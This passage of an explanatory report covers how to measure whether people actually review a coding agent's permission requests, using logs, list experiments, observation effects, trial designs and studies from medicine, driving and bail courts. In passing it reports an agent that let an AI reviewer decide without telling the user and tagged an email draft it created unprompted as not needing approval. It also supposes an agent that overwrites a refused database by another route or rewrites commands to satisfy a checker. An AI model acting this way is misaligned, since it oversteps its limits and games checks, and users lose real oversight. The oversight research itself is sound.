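|---|---|---|
| Software logs | Whether anyone read the request | Too high |
| Settings files | Unread approvals, and whether a setting was in force | Usually too high, but too low if a permissive rule is never used |
| Direct observation | Everything people do when nobody is watching | Too high |
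| Self-report | What people forget or prefer to hide | Too high where the firm forbids bypass |
| List experiments | Who bypasses the control, and how often | Either way, with a wide margin of error |

A settings file shows what the operator chose, which may differ from what she saw. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With the setting "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes let an AI reviewer decide without telling the user. In one case it created an email draft unprompted and tagged the action as not requiring approval. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser, so users had no chance to approve or refuse its actions. Measuring adherence from settings alone would therefore include decisions that users never got to make.

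A safety control can also appear bypassed when it is still active. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier checks commands, the software ignores a user's broadest standing permissions but leaves them in the settings file. A researcher who read only that file would wrongly conclude that the commands they cover run unchecked.

Neither logs nor settings show whether a programmer's eyes went to the request, but an observer can see it.

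### A small list experiment

A list experiment estimates how many people have done something without asking any of them to say whether they did. Suppose a firm wants to know how many of its 400 programmers approved a request last week without reading it. It randomly splits them into two groups of 200 and asks everyone how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones.

The first group gets four ordinary statements:

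- I worked from home on at least one day.
- I worked in the office on at least four days.
- I attended more than five meetings.
- I wrote documentation.

The second group gets the same four statements plus a fifth, "I approved a permission request without reading it." If the first group reports an average of 1.8 true statements and the second reports 2.2, the fifth statement accounts for the difference of 0.4, so an estimated 40% of programmers approved a request without reading it.

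This privacy costs a lot of precision. If the answers have standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.1, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.0²/200 + 1.1²/200) ≈ 0.105

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 61%. Suppose 25% of another 200 programmers admit the behaviour when asked directly. That interval is only 19% to 31%, but it doesn't allow for lying. The gap of 15 points between the two estimates suggests that some people lied, but it could also be chance. To reduce the list experiment's margin of error to 5 points, the firm would need about 3,400 programmers in each group.

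The method also makes several assumptions.

| Assumption | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Chance decides who gets the longer list | The groups differ in experience or come from different teams |
| The fifth statement doesn't change how people count the others | A larger share of people answer "none" to the long list than to the short one |
| People count honestly | The estimate is lower than the share who admit it when asked directly |
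| People read the list | Many finish within seconds |

People for whom all four ordinary statements are true find it hardest to answer honestly, because answering "five" would reveal that the sensitive statement is true as well. The firm should therefore choose ordinary statements that are rarely all true of the same person. For example, working from home and spending four days in the office often rule each other out.

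When the behaviour is rare, careless answers can distort the result more than lies. People who pick a number at random average 2.0 on a list of four items and 2.5 on a list of five, and the difference of 0.5 makes it look as if half of them had approved a request unread. If the true share is 5% and a tenth of people answer at random, the estimate rises to 9.5%.

Even a perfect list experiment estimates only how many people did something at least once. A programmer who approved one request unread counts the same as one who approved 400 unread. The firm also can't match the answers to session records, because it doesn't know who admitted what. The method is most useful in a large organisation with no usable logs, where staff have reason to fear a direct question.

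### How often Claude Code users skip permission requests

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on its coding agent in August 2026, some of which count users and others sessions.

| Finding | Counted in |
|---|---|
| 49.5% had created a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a request | Active users of the command-line version, June 2026 |
| 62% had used the mode without requests or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | Users |
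| 25% started in the mode without requests | Interactive sessions |

Shell commands are typed instructions to the computer, such as one that deletes a folder. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and that another 43% have rules that are almost as broad in practice. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who created a rule. The share of active users who let the agent run almost any shell command is 48% on the first reading and about 24% on the second.

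None of these figures shows how many people have abandoned permission requests. The 62% includes both someone who once chose "don't ask again" for a harmless command and someone who hasn't seen a request in months. Figures on what people have ever done also tend to rise as they use a product longer, even if their habits don't change. The 62% counts people who departed from full review at least once, sometimes in ways the design permits. It doesn't measure what research on medicines calls persistence, which is how long someone continues a treatment before stopping.

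The 25% of sessions can't be converted into a share of users either. Suppose ten people run 30 sessions each, all without requests, and 90 others run ten each, all with requests. Then 300 of 1,200 sessions, or 25%, start without requests, but only 10% of users ever skip them. The figure would also be 25% if every user skipped requests in a quarter of their sessions. Readers could tell these cases apart only if Anthropic published how sessions are spread across users. A session may also change mode after it starts.

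These settings also affect the 97% approval rate, since users can approve or refuse only the requests that their settings still allow to appear.

Comparisons over time will also be difficult, because the control itself can change. On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Users who accept the default see far fewer requests, so a firm that measured adherence by the number of requests answered would record a sharp drop, even though these users hadn't bypassed anything.

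### Why a bypass rate is not a harm rate

Skipping approval requests can be sound practice if the agent works in an isolated environment, such as a disposable copy of a project with no connection to the internet or other systems, because the worst command can then destroy only the copy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways users escape approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving too often. They can isolate the agent, which the article calls safe, or turn off requests, which it calls unsafe in most situations. Users can also do both, but Anthropic hasn't published how many sessions without requests run in isolation.

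That missing number could substantially change the estimate of how many dangerous commands go through. Suppose 25,000 of 100,000 sessions have no requests, and 1% of each kind of session contain one dangerous command. In the 75,000 sessions with requests, people see 750 dangerous commands. If they miss 86%, as Anthropic's testers did, 645 go through. In the sessions without requests, all 250 go through.

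| Sessions without requests that run in isolation | Dangerous commands that reach real systems, with requests | Without requests | Share from sessions without requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 645 | 250 | 28% |
| 20,000 of 25,000 | 645 | 50 | 7% |

The bypass rate is 25% in both rows, but the harm from bypass differs by a factor of five. In the second row, sessions with requests are also more than four times as likely as sessions without them to let a dangerous command reach a real system. The example assumes that no session with requests runs in isolation and that people give the agent equally risky work in both modes, which may not be true.

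Isolation was missing in the tests where Claude attacked real companies, and it can also lapse during ordinary work. Anthropic notes that it takes a lot of upkeep, because people must configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks it. A firm should therefore check what the agent could reach at the time of each command. The share of dangerous commands that had neither a working review nor tested isolation is a more useful measure than the bypass rate.

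### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

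Anthropic concludes that many experienced users have moved from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed, which doesn't necessarily mean they have given up oversight. If so, a study that counted only approvals would record falling adherence even though people were still paying attention.

The figures fit that explanation but don't establish it. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings steered new users towards approving each action. The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had run about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more in their first week than most people ever do. Anthropic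 could check this by following the same users from their first session.

Interruptions could also rise without anyone becoming more watchful, because users who aren't asked to approve actions have to interrupt those they would otherwise have refused. Suppose that experience doesn't affect the interruption rate within either mode and that all sessions have the same number of turns. Moving from 20% to 40% automatic approval would then raise interruptions from 5% to 9% only if people interrupted 21% of turns with automatic approval and 1% without it. A gap that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise. Separate interruption rates for the two modes would show whether it does.

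Most interruptions also have little to do with safety. According to Anthropic, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic doesn't list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons, although some corrections could have been for that purpose. The interruption rate shows that someone was following the work, but not that they would have caught a dangerous command.

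*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real coding sessions, gives somewhat lower figures. Its Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked with the agent. Counting only interruptions misses the corrections users made after the agent had finished a turn, which were even more common. Those corrections can repair bad code, but they come too late to stop the agent from deleting a database.

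For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic had to infer from the text of each interaction whether a person was involved. Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Even where a person was involved, this method measures formal adherence at best.

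### How being watched raises adherence

A firm could put an observer beside its programmers to see whether they read requests, but many would probably read more carefully while being watched. People's tendency to behave differently when observed is called the Hawthorne effect. Hospitals have measured it by comparing how often staff clean their hands with and without an observer in the room.

Hagel, Reischke and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance*, fitted 70 hand disinfectant dispensers in a German intensive care unit with electronic counters. An observer sat in a four-bed room for two hours at a time and told the nurses she was there to watch hand hygiene. Over 48 visits, the counters recorded 21 uses an hour while she was present and 8 an hour during the rest of the same shifts.

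The observer saw staff clean their hands on 51% of the occasions that called for it. There were about 11 such occasions per patient per hour, but when she was absent the dispensers recorded only about two uses per patient per hour. If the number of occasions stayed the same, adherence was below 20%. She chose her visit times on the day, at random according to Hagel and colleagues, who couldn't control for workload. If her visits fell in busier hours, part of the difference came from staff having more occasions to clean their hands. The difference could also understate the effect of monitoring, because staff knew the dispensers were counting and may have cleaned their hands more than they would have with no monitoring.

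Each instrument could also supply information that the other missed. The dispenser data didn't distinguish nurses from visitors or show whether a nurse had cleaned her hands properly. The observer could identify the moments when hands should be cleaned, but human observers typically see only 1% to 3% of them. A firm could likewise combine its instruments by logging all year and using a few visits to learn what it usually means when someone approves quickly or opens the details.

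A Brazilian hospital got a similar result with sensors that detected both the occasions for hand cleaning and the cleaning itself. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that the sensors measured 70.6% adherence with an observer present and 40.3% without one. Both figures came from the sensors, so a difference between human and electronic counting can't explain the gap.

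The effect of observation varies too much to correct for by dividing every observed rate by a fixed number. Hagel and colleagues cite studies in which observation raised adherence from 32% to 89%, from 29% to 45%, and from 40% to 47%, or by factors of about 1.2 to 2.8. Even if the effect stayed within that range, programmers who read 60% of their requests while observed could read anywhere from about 21% to 51% when unobserved.

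Some studies find that open observation doesn't change adherence. In Iranian intensive care units, hand antisepsis adherence was 58.4% when staff knew about the observer and 60.3% when they didn't, according to *Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence*. Those staff may have been used to observers, or they may have recognised the covert ones and so known they were being watched both times. US infection-control guidance, the *SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation*, warns that staff sometimes notice covert observers. It advises against using open observation to measure routine adherence, but accepts it for checking technique and correcting lapses on the spot.

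Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020) found in *Out of sight, out of mind* that the observation effect also lasts only a limited time, so an occasional inspection probably won't keep adherence high. This helps measurement, because logs from the weeks after a visit may again reflect ordinary behaviour. A firm can estimate its own observation effect by comparing how long requests stay on screen with and without an observer. It can also keep the exact purpose of a study from programmers, as Anthropic did in its test of permission prompts.

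### How drivers adapted to attention reminders

People adapt to safety controls, as they do to observers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, studied this with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, using cars that can steer and keep their speed on a motorway but need the driver to stay attentive. If the car doesn't detect the driver's hands on the wheel, it shows a reminder. If she doesn't respond, the warnings escalate until the car slows down and locks her out of the system for the rest of the trip.

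*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot for four weeks. None had used such a system before. They drove 12,161 miles with the system on and received 3,858 reminders.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that did not escalate, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
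| Driver had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |

The rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, but drivers had their hands off the wheel more often around the time of a reminder, looked away from the road more and did more unrelated things. They had learned how long they could ignore the road and how quickly they had to respond. Counting only escalated warnings would therefore capture the improvement in formal adherence but miss the decline in effective adherence.

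In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that people learn to do whatever the system accepts as attention. The same could happen with permission requests. If a firm keeps every request on screen for ten seconds, programmers may just wait, and time on screen will no longer show whether they read the request.

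The system's count of reminders is a poor measure of inattention. The sensor detected turning force, not touch, so in about half of the reminders that did not escalate, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. Mueller and colleagues instead had trained staff label video of the drivers' hands and eyes. But they labelled only the periods around reminders, so the 43% doesn't describe all driving in week four. Darkness and camera limits also left gaps in the video data.

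The sample was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Every driver had reminders throughout, so the study can't show whether drivers would have become less attentive without them. Drivers may have grown more comfortable with Autopilot, and the reminders could have slowed the decline in attention.

A second study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, compared 29 drivers' behaviour in a Volvo with and without its driving assistance. It found that two of the three groups were more likely to be distracted while using the system in the second fortnight than in the first. The third group was highly distracted from the start, more than 30% of the time according to IIHS. A before-and-after comparison would have found little change in that group, although drivers were more distracted when using the assistance than when driving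 without it throughout.

The groups used different versions of the software, and the researchers recruited only frequent motorway drivers for the third group, so the study can't explain why that group differed. A firm that introduces a new approval step should start measuring on the first day, since some people may adapt within hours. It should continue long enough to see slower changes, like those that took these drivers weeks.

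## Estimating what a control does when not everyone uses it

A firm that knows how many programmers use a control still has to measure its effect on them. Suppose the firm adds a second confirmation screen to its coding agent. After a programmer approves a command, the screen lists everything the command would change, and she must approve the command again. Programmers can switch the screen off. The firm randomly assigns 200 programmers to get the screen and 200 to a comparison group without it, and plants 20 dangerous commands in each programmer's work.

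The comparison group approves 12% of the dangerous commands and the assigned group approves 9%. In the assigned group, 120 people (60%) keep the screen on and 80 switch it off on the first day. The firm can now give three different answers about whether the control works.

### Three answers from one trial

The assignment effect is the difference in outcomes between everyone the firm assigned to the screen and everyone in the comparison group, whether or not they used it. Medical researchers call this the intention-to-treat effect. Here it is 9 − 12 = −3 percentage points, which is the effect of introducing a screen that people can switch off.

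A per-protocol comparison includes only people who followed the rules for their group. The 120 users approved 5% of the dangerous commands. Everyone in the comparison group worked without the screen, as required, so that group's rate stays at 12% and the difference is 5 − 12 = −7 percentage points.

The complier effect is the effect on people who use the screen because the firm assigned it to them. If the screen did nothing for the 80 people who switched it off, the whole fall of 3 points must come from the other 60%:

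complier effect = assignment effect ÷ share who use the control = −3 ÷ 0.60 = −5 points

The per-protocol figure of −7 overstates the screen's effect because careful people were more likely to keep the screen on. The comparison group, which never had the screen, includes both careful and less careful people.

| | People | Dangerous commands approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned, kept the screen on | 120 | 120 of 2,400 | 5% |
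| Assigned, switched it off | 80 | 240 of 1,600 | 15% |
| **All assigned** | 200 | 360 of 4,000 | 9% |
| Comparison, would have kept it on | 120 | 240 of 2,400 | 10% |
| Comparison, would have switched it off | 80 | 240 of 1,600 | 15% |
| **All in the comparison group** | 200 | 480 of 4,000 | 12% |

The users' rate fell by 5 points, from 10% to 5%. The other 2 points of the per-protocol figure reflect a difference that existed before anyone saw the screen. Comparing users with non-users inside the assigned group would overstate the effect even more, giving 5 − 15 = −10 points.

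The firm can't observe the 10% directly, because it doesn't know which members of the comparison group would have kept the screen on, but it can calculate it. The people who switched the screen off approved 15%, and random assignment means that about 40% of the comparison group are people like them. If x is the percentage approved by the remaining 60%, then 0.6x + 0.4 × 15 = 12, so x is 10.

The complier effect is less precise than the assignment effect, because dividing by 0.6 also widens the margin of error. If decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.3 to −0.7 for the assignment effect and from about −9 to −1 for the complier effect.

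The firm can't tell from any of the three figures what would happen if it made the screen compulsory. If the 80 people who switched it off clicked through it without reading, the overall error rate would stay at 9%. If the screen helped them by 5 points too, the rate would fall to 7%. They also have more errors to prevent than the users did, so the rate could conceivably fall below 7%. To find out, the firm should run a trial in which nobody can switch the screen off.

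### What the −5 assumes

The screen has to be assigned at random. If managers instead give it to careful people who would have approved only 11% of dangerous commands without it, one of the 3 points is not due to the screen, and the true effect on users is −2 ÷ 0.6, or about −3.3 points. A firm would have this problem if it compared Claude Code plans where auto mode had become the default with plans where it hadn't, because different customers buy different plans. Differences between the groups in experience or approval habits before the trial are a warning sign of this.

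Assignment must also have no effect except through use. Suppose the firm gives only the assigned group a training session on dangerous commands when it introduces the screen. Some people learn from the session and then switch the screen off, so the non-users' rate falls from 15% to 13.5%. The assigned group's overall rate falls to 8.4%, and the formula gives −3.6 ÷ 0.6 = −6. The estimated effect on users now includes an improvement that happened among the non-users. This error is much larger when few people use the control. If 10% used the screen and the training lowered everyone's rate by half a point, the training alone would add 5 points to the estimated reduction. The firm can avoid the problem by giving both groups the same training.

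The third assumption is that assignment doesn't cause anyone to reject a screen they would otherwise have used. This holds automatically if the comparison group can't get the screen. It may fail if the screen is an optional setting for everyone and assignment only means that the firm switches it on by default. Some people assigned the default may resent it and switch off a screen they would have switched on themselves. Some people in the comparison group will also switch the screen on, so the formula has to divide by the difference in use between the groups.

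Suppose assignment leads 65% of people to use the screen and 5% to abandon it, so use differs by 60 points. If the screen prevents 5 points of harmful approvals among the 65% but 11 among the 5%, the assignment effect is 0.65 × (−5) + 0.05 × 11 = −2.7. The formula divides this by 0.60 and gives −4.5, when the effect among the 65% is −5. There would be no error if the screen helped both groups equally. Researchers can't detect the 5% from usage figures, because 65 minus 5 gives the same difference as 60 minus 0. They could get some idea of how many such people there are by asking people before the trial whether they would choose the screen, then checking later whether those who said yes switched it off.

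These estimates also assume that operators don't influence one another. Programmers on the same project often share a file of rules for the agent. Someone who notices a dangerous command on the new screen may add a rule that blocks it, which also protects colleagues in the comparison group. If the comparison group's rate falls from 12% to 10.5% as a result, the assignment effect shrinks to −1.5 percentage points and the complier effect to −2.5, even though the screen is now helping more people. The firm could check shared files for new rules, or assign whole projects instead of individuals.

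### When the records of use are wrong

Errors in the record of who used the control don't change the assignment effect, but they can distort the complier effect, which depends on the total number of users. Suppose the software logs 60% of people as users because their screens were on, but a quarter of them clicked through without reading. Only 45% really used the screen. If the screen had no effect on people who didn't read it, its effect on those who did was −3 ÷ 0.45, or about −6.7 points. The logged share gives −3 ÷ 0.60, or −5 points, which is still the effect of having the screen on, averaged over readers and non-readers, but not the effect of reading it. If the log instead missed some real users and showed only 40%, the estimate would be −3 ÷ 0.40, or −7.5 points.

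Logging mistakes that cancel out in the total number of users don't change the complier effect, but they do change the per-protocol comparison. Suppose the log records 12 typical users as non-users and 12 typical non-users as users. The total is still 120 and the complier effect is still −5. But the people recorded as users now have a rate of 6% instead of 5%, so the per-protocol figure moves from −7 to −6, which is closer to the truth only by coincidence.

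A yes/no record is also too crude for people who use the screen some of the time, so the firm should record use for each command. It should define "use" before the trial, because a manager who knows that someone approved a disastrous command may be tempted to conclude that she wasn't really using the screen.

### A judge who could ignore the advice

People can also keep a control switched on but ignore its output. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studies this with a risk score used in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score uses nine facts about an arrestee's age and criminal history to predict whether he will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns these predictions into a recommendation for the judge, who can release the arrestee on a signed promise to return or require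 him to deposit cash.

A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the judge received the score and recommendation only for even-numbered cases. This is close to random assignment because the lawyers couldn't influence the number. The published analysis covers 1,891 cases, each the arrestee's first in the study.

The judge released people without a deposit in 74.8% of cases when she couldn't see the score and 74.4% when she could. The score still influenced some of her decisions, which matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without it and 75.5% with it. The release rate barely changed because she became stricter in some cases and more lenient in others.

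Whether the changes were improvements depends on how the arrestees would behave under each bail decision. Imai and colleagues sort cases into three types. In a preventable case, the arrestee would commit a crime if released without a deposit but not if the judge set cash bail. In a risky case, he would commit a crime under either decision, and in a safe case, under neither. Good advice should make the judge stricter in preventable cases and more lenient in safe ones.

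Nobody can tell from the records which type most cases belong to, because each arrestee received only one decision. But random assignment makes the mix of types about the same with and without the score. Imai and colleagues also assume that the score affects arrestees only through the judge's decision, that decisions in one case don't affect another, and that a stricter decision never causes a crime. The last assumption could fail if paying bail left someone so short of money that he stole.

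Under these assumptions, any change in the crime rate must come from preventable cases. If crime falls when the judge sees the score, she must have become stricter in those cases on balance. In the published counts, the share of arrestees who committed a new crime fell from 28.0% without the score to 27.3% with it. But missed court dates rose from 29.3% to 29.7% and violent crime from 5.2% to 6.3%. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance.

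This reasoning gives the direction of the effect on preventable cases but not its size. A fall of 0.7 points in new crimes could mean that the judge became slightly stricter in many preventable cases or much stricter in a few. The data limit the possible size, but to estimate it exactly, Imai and colleagues have to assume that they know everything relevant that the judge knew. This assumption is doubtful because she also read a police officer's sworn account and sometimes heard about the arrestee's job and family. They therefore test how much the results would change if such information mattered.

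### The outcome of the decision not taken

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) avoid some of these assumptions in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by asking a narrower question about the same court. They call a decision wrong if the judge released someone who went on to offend, or set cash bail for someone who would have behaved well if released without it. Researchers can count the first kind of error but not the second, because they never see how someone given cash bail would have behaved without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

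A firm has the same problem with real commands. If a programmer refuses a command, it never runs, and without a separate test nobody learns whether it would have done damage. Suppose a firm randomly shows or hides an AI checker's verdict on 20,000 real commands:

| | Verdict hidden | Verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, did damage | 60 | 30 |
| Approved, did no damage | 9,540 | 9,470 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 400 | 500 |

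The firm can estimate how much showing the verdict changed the number of needless refusals, even though it can't tell how many of the 400 refusals in the left-hand column were needless. That number could be anywhere from none to all of them. Because verdicts were shown at random, both columns should contain about the same number of harmless commands. Programmers approved 70 fewer harmless commands when they saw the verdict, so they must have needlessly refused about 70 more.

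Showing the verdict thus prevented 30 misses but caused 70 needless refusals. Showing it is worthwhile if a needless refusal costs the firm less than 30/70, or about 43%, of what a miss costs. If both errors cost the same, the firm should hide the verdict. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a statistical test of which cost ratios favour giving the advice and which favour withholding it.

The method assumes that the verdict affects the outcome only through the programmer's decision. This assumption fails if the agent reads the verdict and rewrites its later commands to satisfy the checker. Randomising command by command also gives programmers less time to form habits than full deployment would.

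Applying the method to the court counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes gives a wrongful release rate of 22.4% of arrestees when the judge worked without the score. She set cash bail for another 25.2%, and an unknown share of those decisions were wrong, so her total error rate could be anywhere from 22% to 48%. The change in her error rate is much easier to estimate. It fell by about 1.7 percentage points when she had the score (95% confidence interval from a fall of 9 to a rise of 6). Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between cases, also found no significant improvement.

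They also estimate how well the score would have done alone, although the experiment never used it alone to make decisions. When the score and the judge agree, they make the same errors, so these cases don't affect the comparison. In 20.7% of the cases the judge decided without seeing the score, she released someone for whom the score recommended bail, and the outcome is on record. The outcome of release is unknown only in the 9.4% of cases where she set bail and the score recommended release. Assuming the worst and then the best about those cases gives a range for the difference in error rates. The range is narrower when the judge and the score disagree less.

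The score alone would have set unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. For violent crime, the judge working alone was preferable whenever an unnecessary bail decision counted at least 0.35 times as much as a wrongful release. Llama 3, an older open language model, was also harsher than the judge when Ben-Michael and colleagues gave it the same facts. This is weak evidence about current models, but anyone who can run a newer model on the same cases could compare it with the judge in the same way, without a new trial.

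Ben-Michael and colleagues need fewer assumptions partly because they don't consider whether cash bail would have stopped an arrestee from offending. If he offends after being released, they count the release as an error either way. Imai and colleagues separate the preventable cases from the others, which requires more assumptions. The distinction can also matter for coding agents. If a programmer refuses a command that deletes a database and the agent then overwrites the database by another route, her refusal was correct but didn't prevent the data loss.

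### Decisions that change because of the advice

The complier effect for the second confirmation step was its effect on people who used it because the firm assigned it to them. In an appendix, Wang and Baiocchi apply the same idea to individual decisions. They sort decisions by whether the operator's choice would match the advice if she saw it, and whether it would match if she didn't.

| Decision | Agrees without seeing the advice | Agrees when she sees it |
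|---|---|---|
| Always aligned | Yes | Yes |
| Never aligned | No | No |
| Yielding | No | Yes |
| Contrarian | Yes | No |

Advice can improve or worsen a yielding decision, but it can't change one that is always or never aligned. If there are no contrarian decisions, the effect of the advice on yielding decisions is

change in outcomes ÷ change in agreement

The AI checker from the earlier examples was right 90% of the time. Under growing automation bias, programmers who always had it agreed with it 20 points more often than those who never did, and were 16 points more accurate. The checker's effect on accuracy in the decisions where programmers gave way to it is therefore 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8. In those decisions, they went from wrong to right nine times in ten and from right to wrong once in ten, which is no better than if they had given way at random.

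Under calibrated reliance, the programmers' agreement with the checker rose by 20 points when the checker was right and not at all when it was wrong, or by 18 points overall. Accuracy also rose by 18 points, so the effect is 18 ÷ 18 = 1.

The measure also helps explain habituation. Suppose new users agree with the checker 10 percentage points more often and are 8 points more accurate, so the effect on their yielding decisions is 8/10, or 0.8. If the effect is still 0.8 after months of use, people are only giving way more often, but if it has risen to 1, they have also learned when to give way. Wang and Baiocchi show that researchers can also estimate the average features of yielding decisions, such as how often they involve a database, even though nobody can identify individual yielding decisions.

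The formula's weak point is its assumption that seeing the checker's verdict never leads someone to decide against it. That seems a strong assumption for a tool that is often wrong, because a programmer who is tired of false alarms may dismiss a warning about a command that she would have refused on her own. A firm could look for types of command on which people agree with the checker less often when they see its verdict.

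### Developers who refused to work without AI

All these methods start from the people and tasks in the trial, so they can't correct for those that never entered it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem when it repeated an experiment on how AI affects programmers' speed (METR, 2026).

Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the original experiment, from early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 of their own tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to save time and afterwards believed that it had, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). This is an assignment effect, because developers didn't have to use AI when it was allowed.

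METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By then many developers relied on coding agents, and more of them than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

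Random assignment can't fix this, because it only makes the submitted tasks comparable across groups. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40. The average saving is 30%. If she holds back 20 of the tasks on which AI helps most, the average for the remaining 80 is 22.5%. A larger trial would only estimate the 22.5% more precisely.

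Other problems arose after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. An unfinished task has no completion time, so if people mostly abandon the slowest tasks, working without AI looks faster than it was, much as a per-protocol comparison can mislead by leaving people out. Developers who ran an agent on one task while working on another also found it hard to say how long either had taken.

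The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks AI probably saved more time than they suggest. That is likely, given which developers and tasks were missing, but the figures don't show how much more. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It attributes most of the reluctance to developers' higher expectations of AI but accepts that the lower pay probably contributed. The change from taking 19% more time to taking 18% less therefore doesn't measure how much the tools improved.

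METR is considering several other designs, each with a different weakness. More people might follow the rules in shorter experiments with higher pay, but these would reveal less about ordinary work. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks stops developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks may not resemble their own. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI removes the reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. That trial would also need more developers, because METR could no longer compare the same developer's work with and without AI.

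METR also plans to use records of ordinary work, tests of agents working alone, and questionnaires. The questionnaires will need careful wording because developers in the original experiment were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower. In a later review of Anthropic, METR gave very little weight to staff estimates that AI made them up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

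A trial of a safety control could fail in the same way. Programmers who hate the second confirmation step may decline to join, or do their riskiest clean-up work on days when the trial isn't running. The firm should draw tasks from its task list instead of asking programmers to submit them, and record who declined and why. It could also ask everyone, including those who decline, how much they expect the step to slow them down. If those who decline expect a much greater delay than those who join, the trial probably overstates how many people would use the step once the firm introduces it for everyone.

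## Judging whether a measured rate holds in real use

A miss rate describes the people studied and the work they did. A firm that applies the rate to its own programmers assumes they would do about as well, and that assumption can be wrong even if the study was sound.

### What differs between a study and real work

| Difference | Likely error in the study's miss rate | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes: mistakes in the study cost nothing | Too high | Show the same planted commands in practice code and in people's own projects |
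| Frequency: danger is more common in the study | Too low | Give randomly chosen groups different numbers of planted errors |
| Workload: sessions in the study are shorter | Too low | Place errors at random points and compare early misses with late ones |
| Expertise: participants know more or less than real users | Too low if they know more, too high if they know less | Report misses separately by experience |
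| Knowledge of being tested | Too low | Compare approval times in the logs before, during and after the study |
| Interface: the study shows danger more or less clearly than the product | Too low if more clearly, too high if less | Have people judge the same commands on both displays |
| Model version: the agent now makes different mistakes | Either way | Plant mistakes that the current version has made |

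People say they pay more attention when more is at stake. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Three interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent ran in a controlled environment. Anthropic's testers, who worked in a practice codebase, may therefore have missed more than they would at work. But these findings are self-reported, and nearly half of those surveyed also believed that they read permission requests carefully.

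*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which dangerous actions were unusually frequent. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The published figures imply that people who approved each action themselves stopped about 60% of the seven, while an automated reviewer stopped about 54%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Anthropic's study, people caught 13.6% and the classifier 89%. A firm choosing between human and automated review would draw very different conclusions from the two studies. The prevalence effect may explain part of the contrast, but the participants, tasks and automated reviewers also differed.

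Most studies probably give results that are too favourable, because few run long enough to reproduce the workload of a full working day. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee said there were too many to go through. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesises that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. A firm whose sessions run to 200 requests can't assume that a rate measured over the first 50 holds for the rest.

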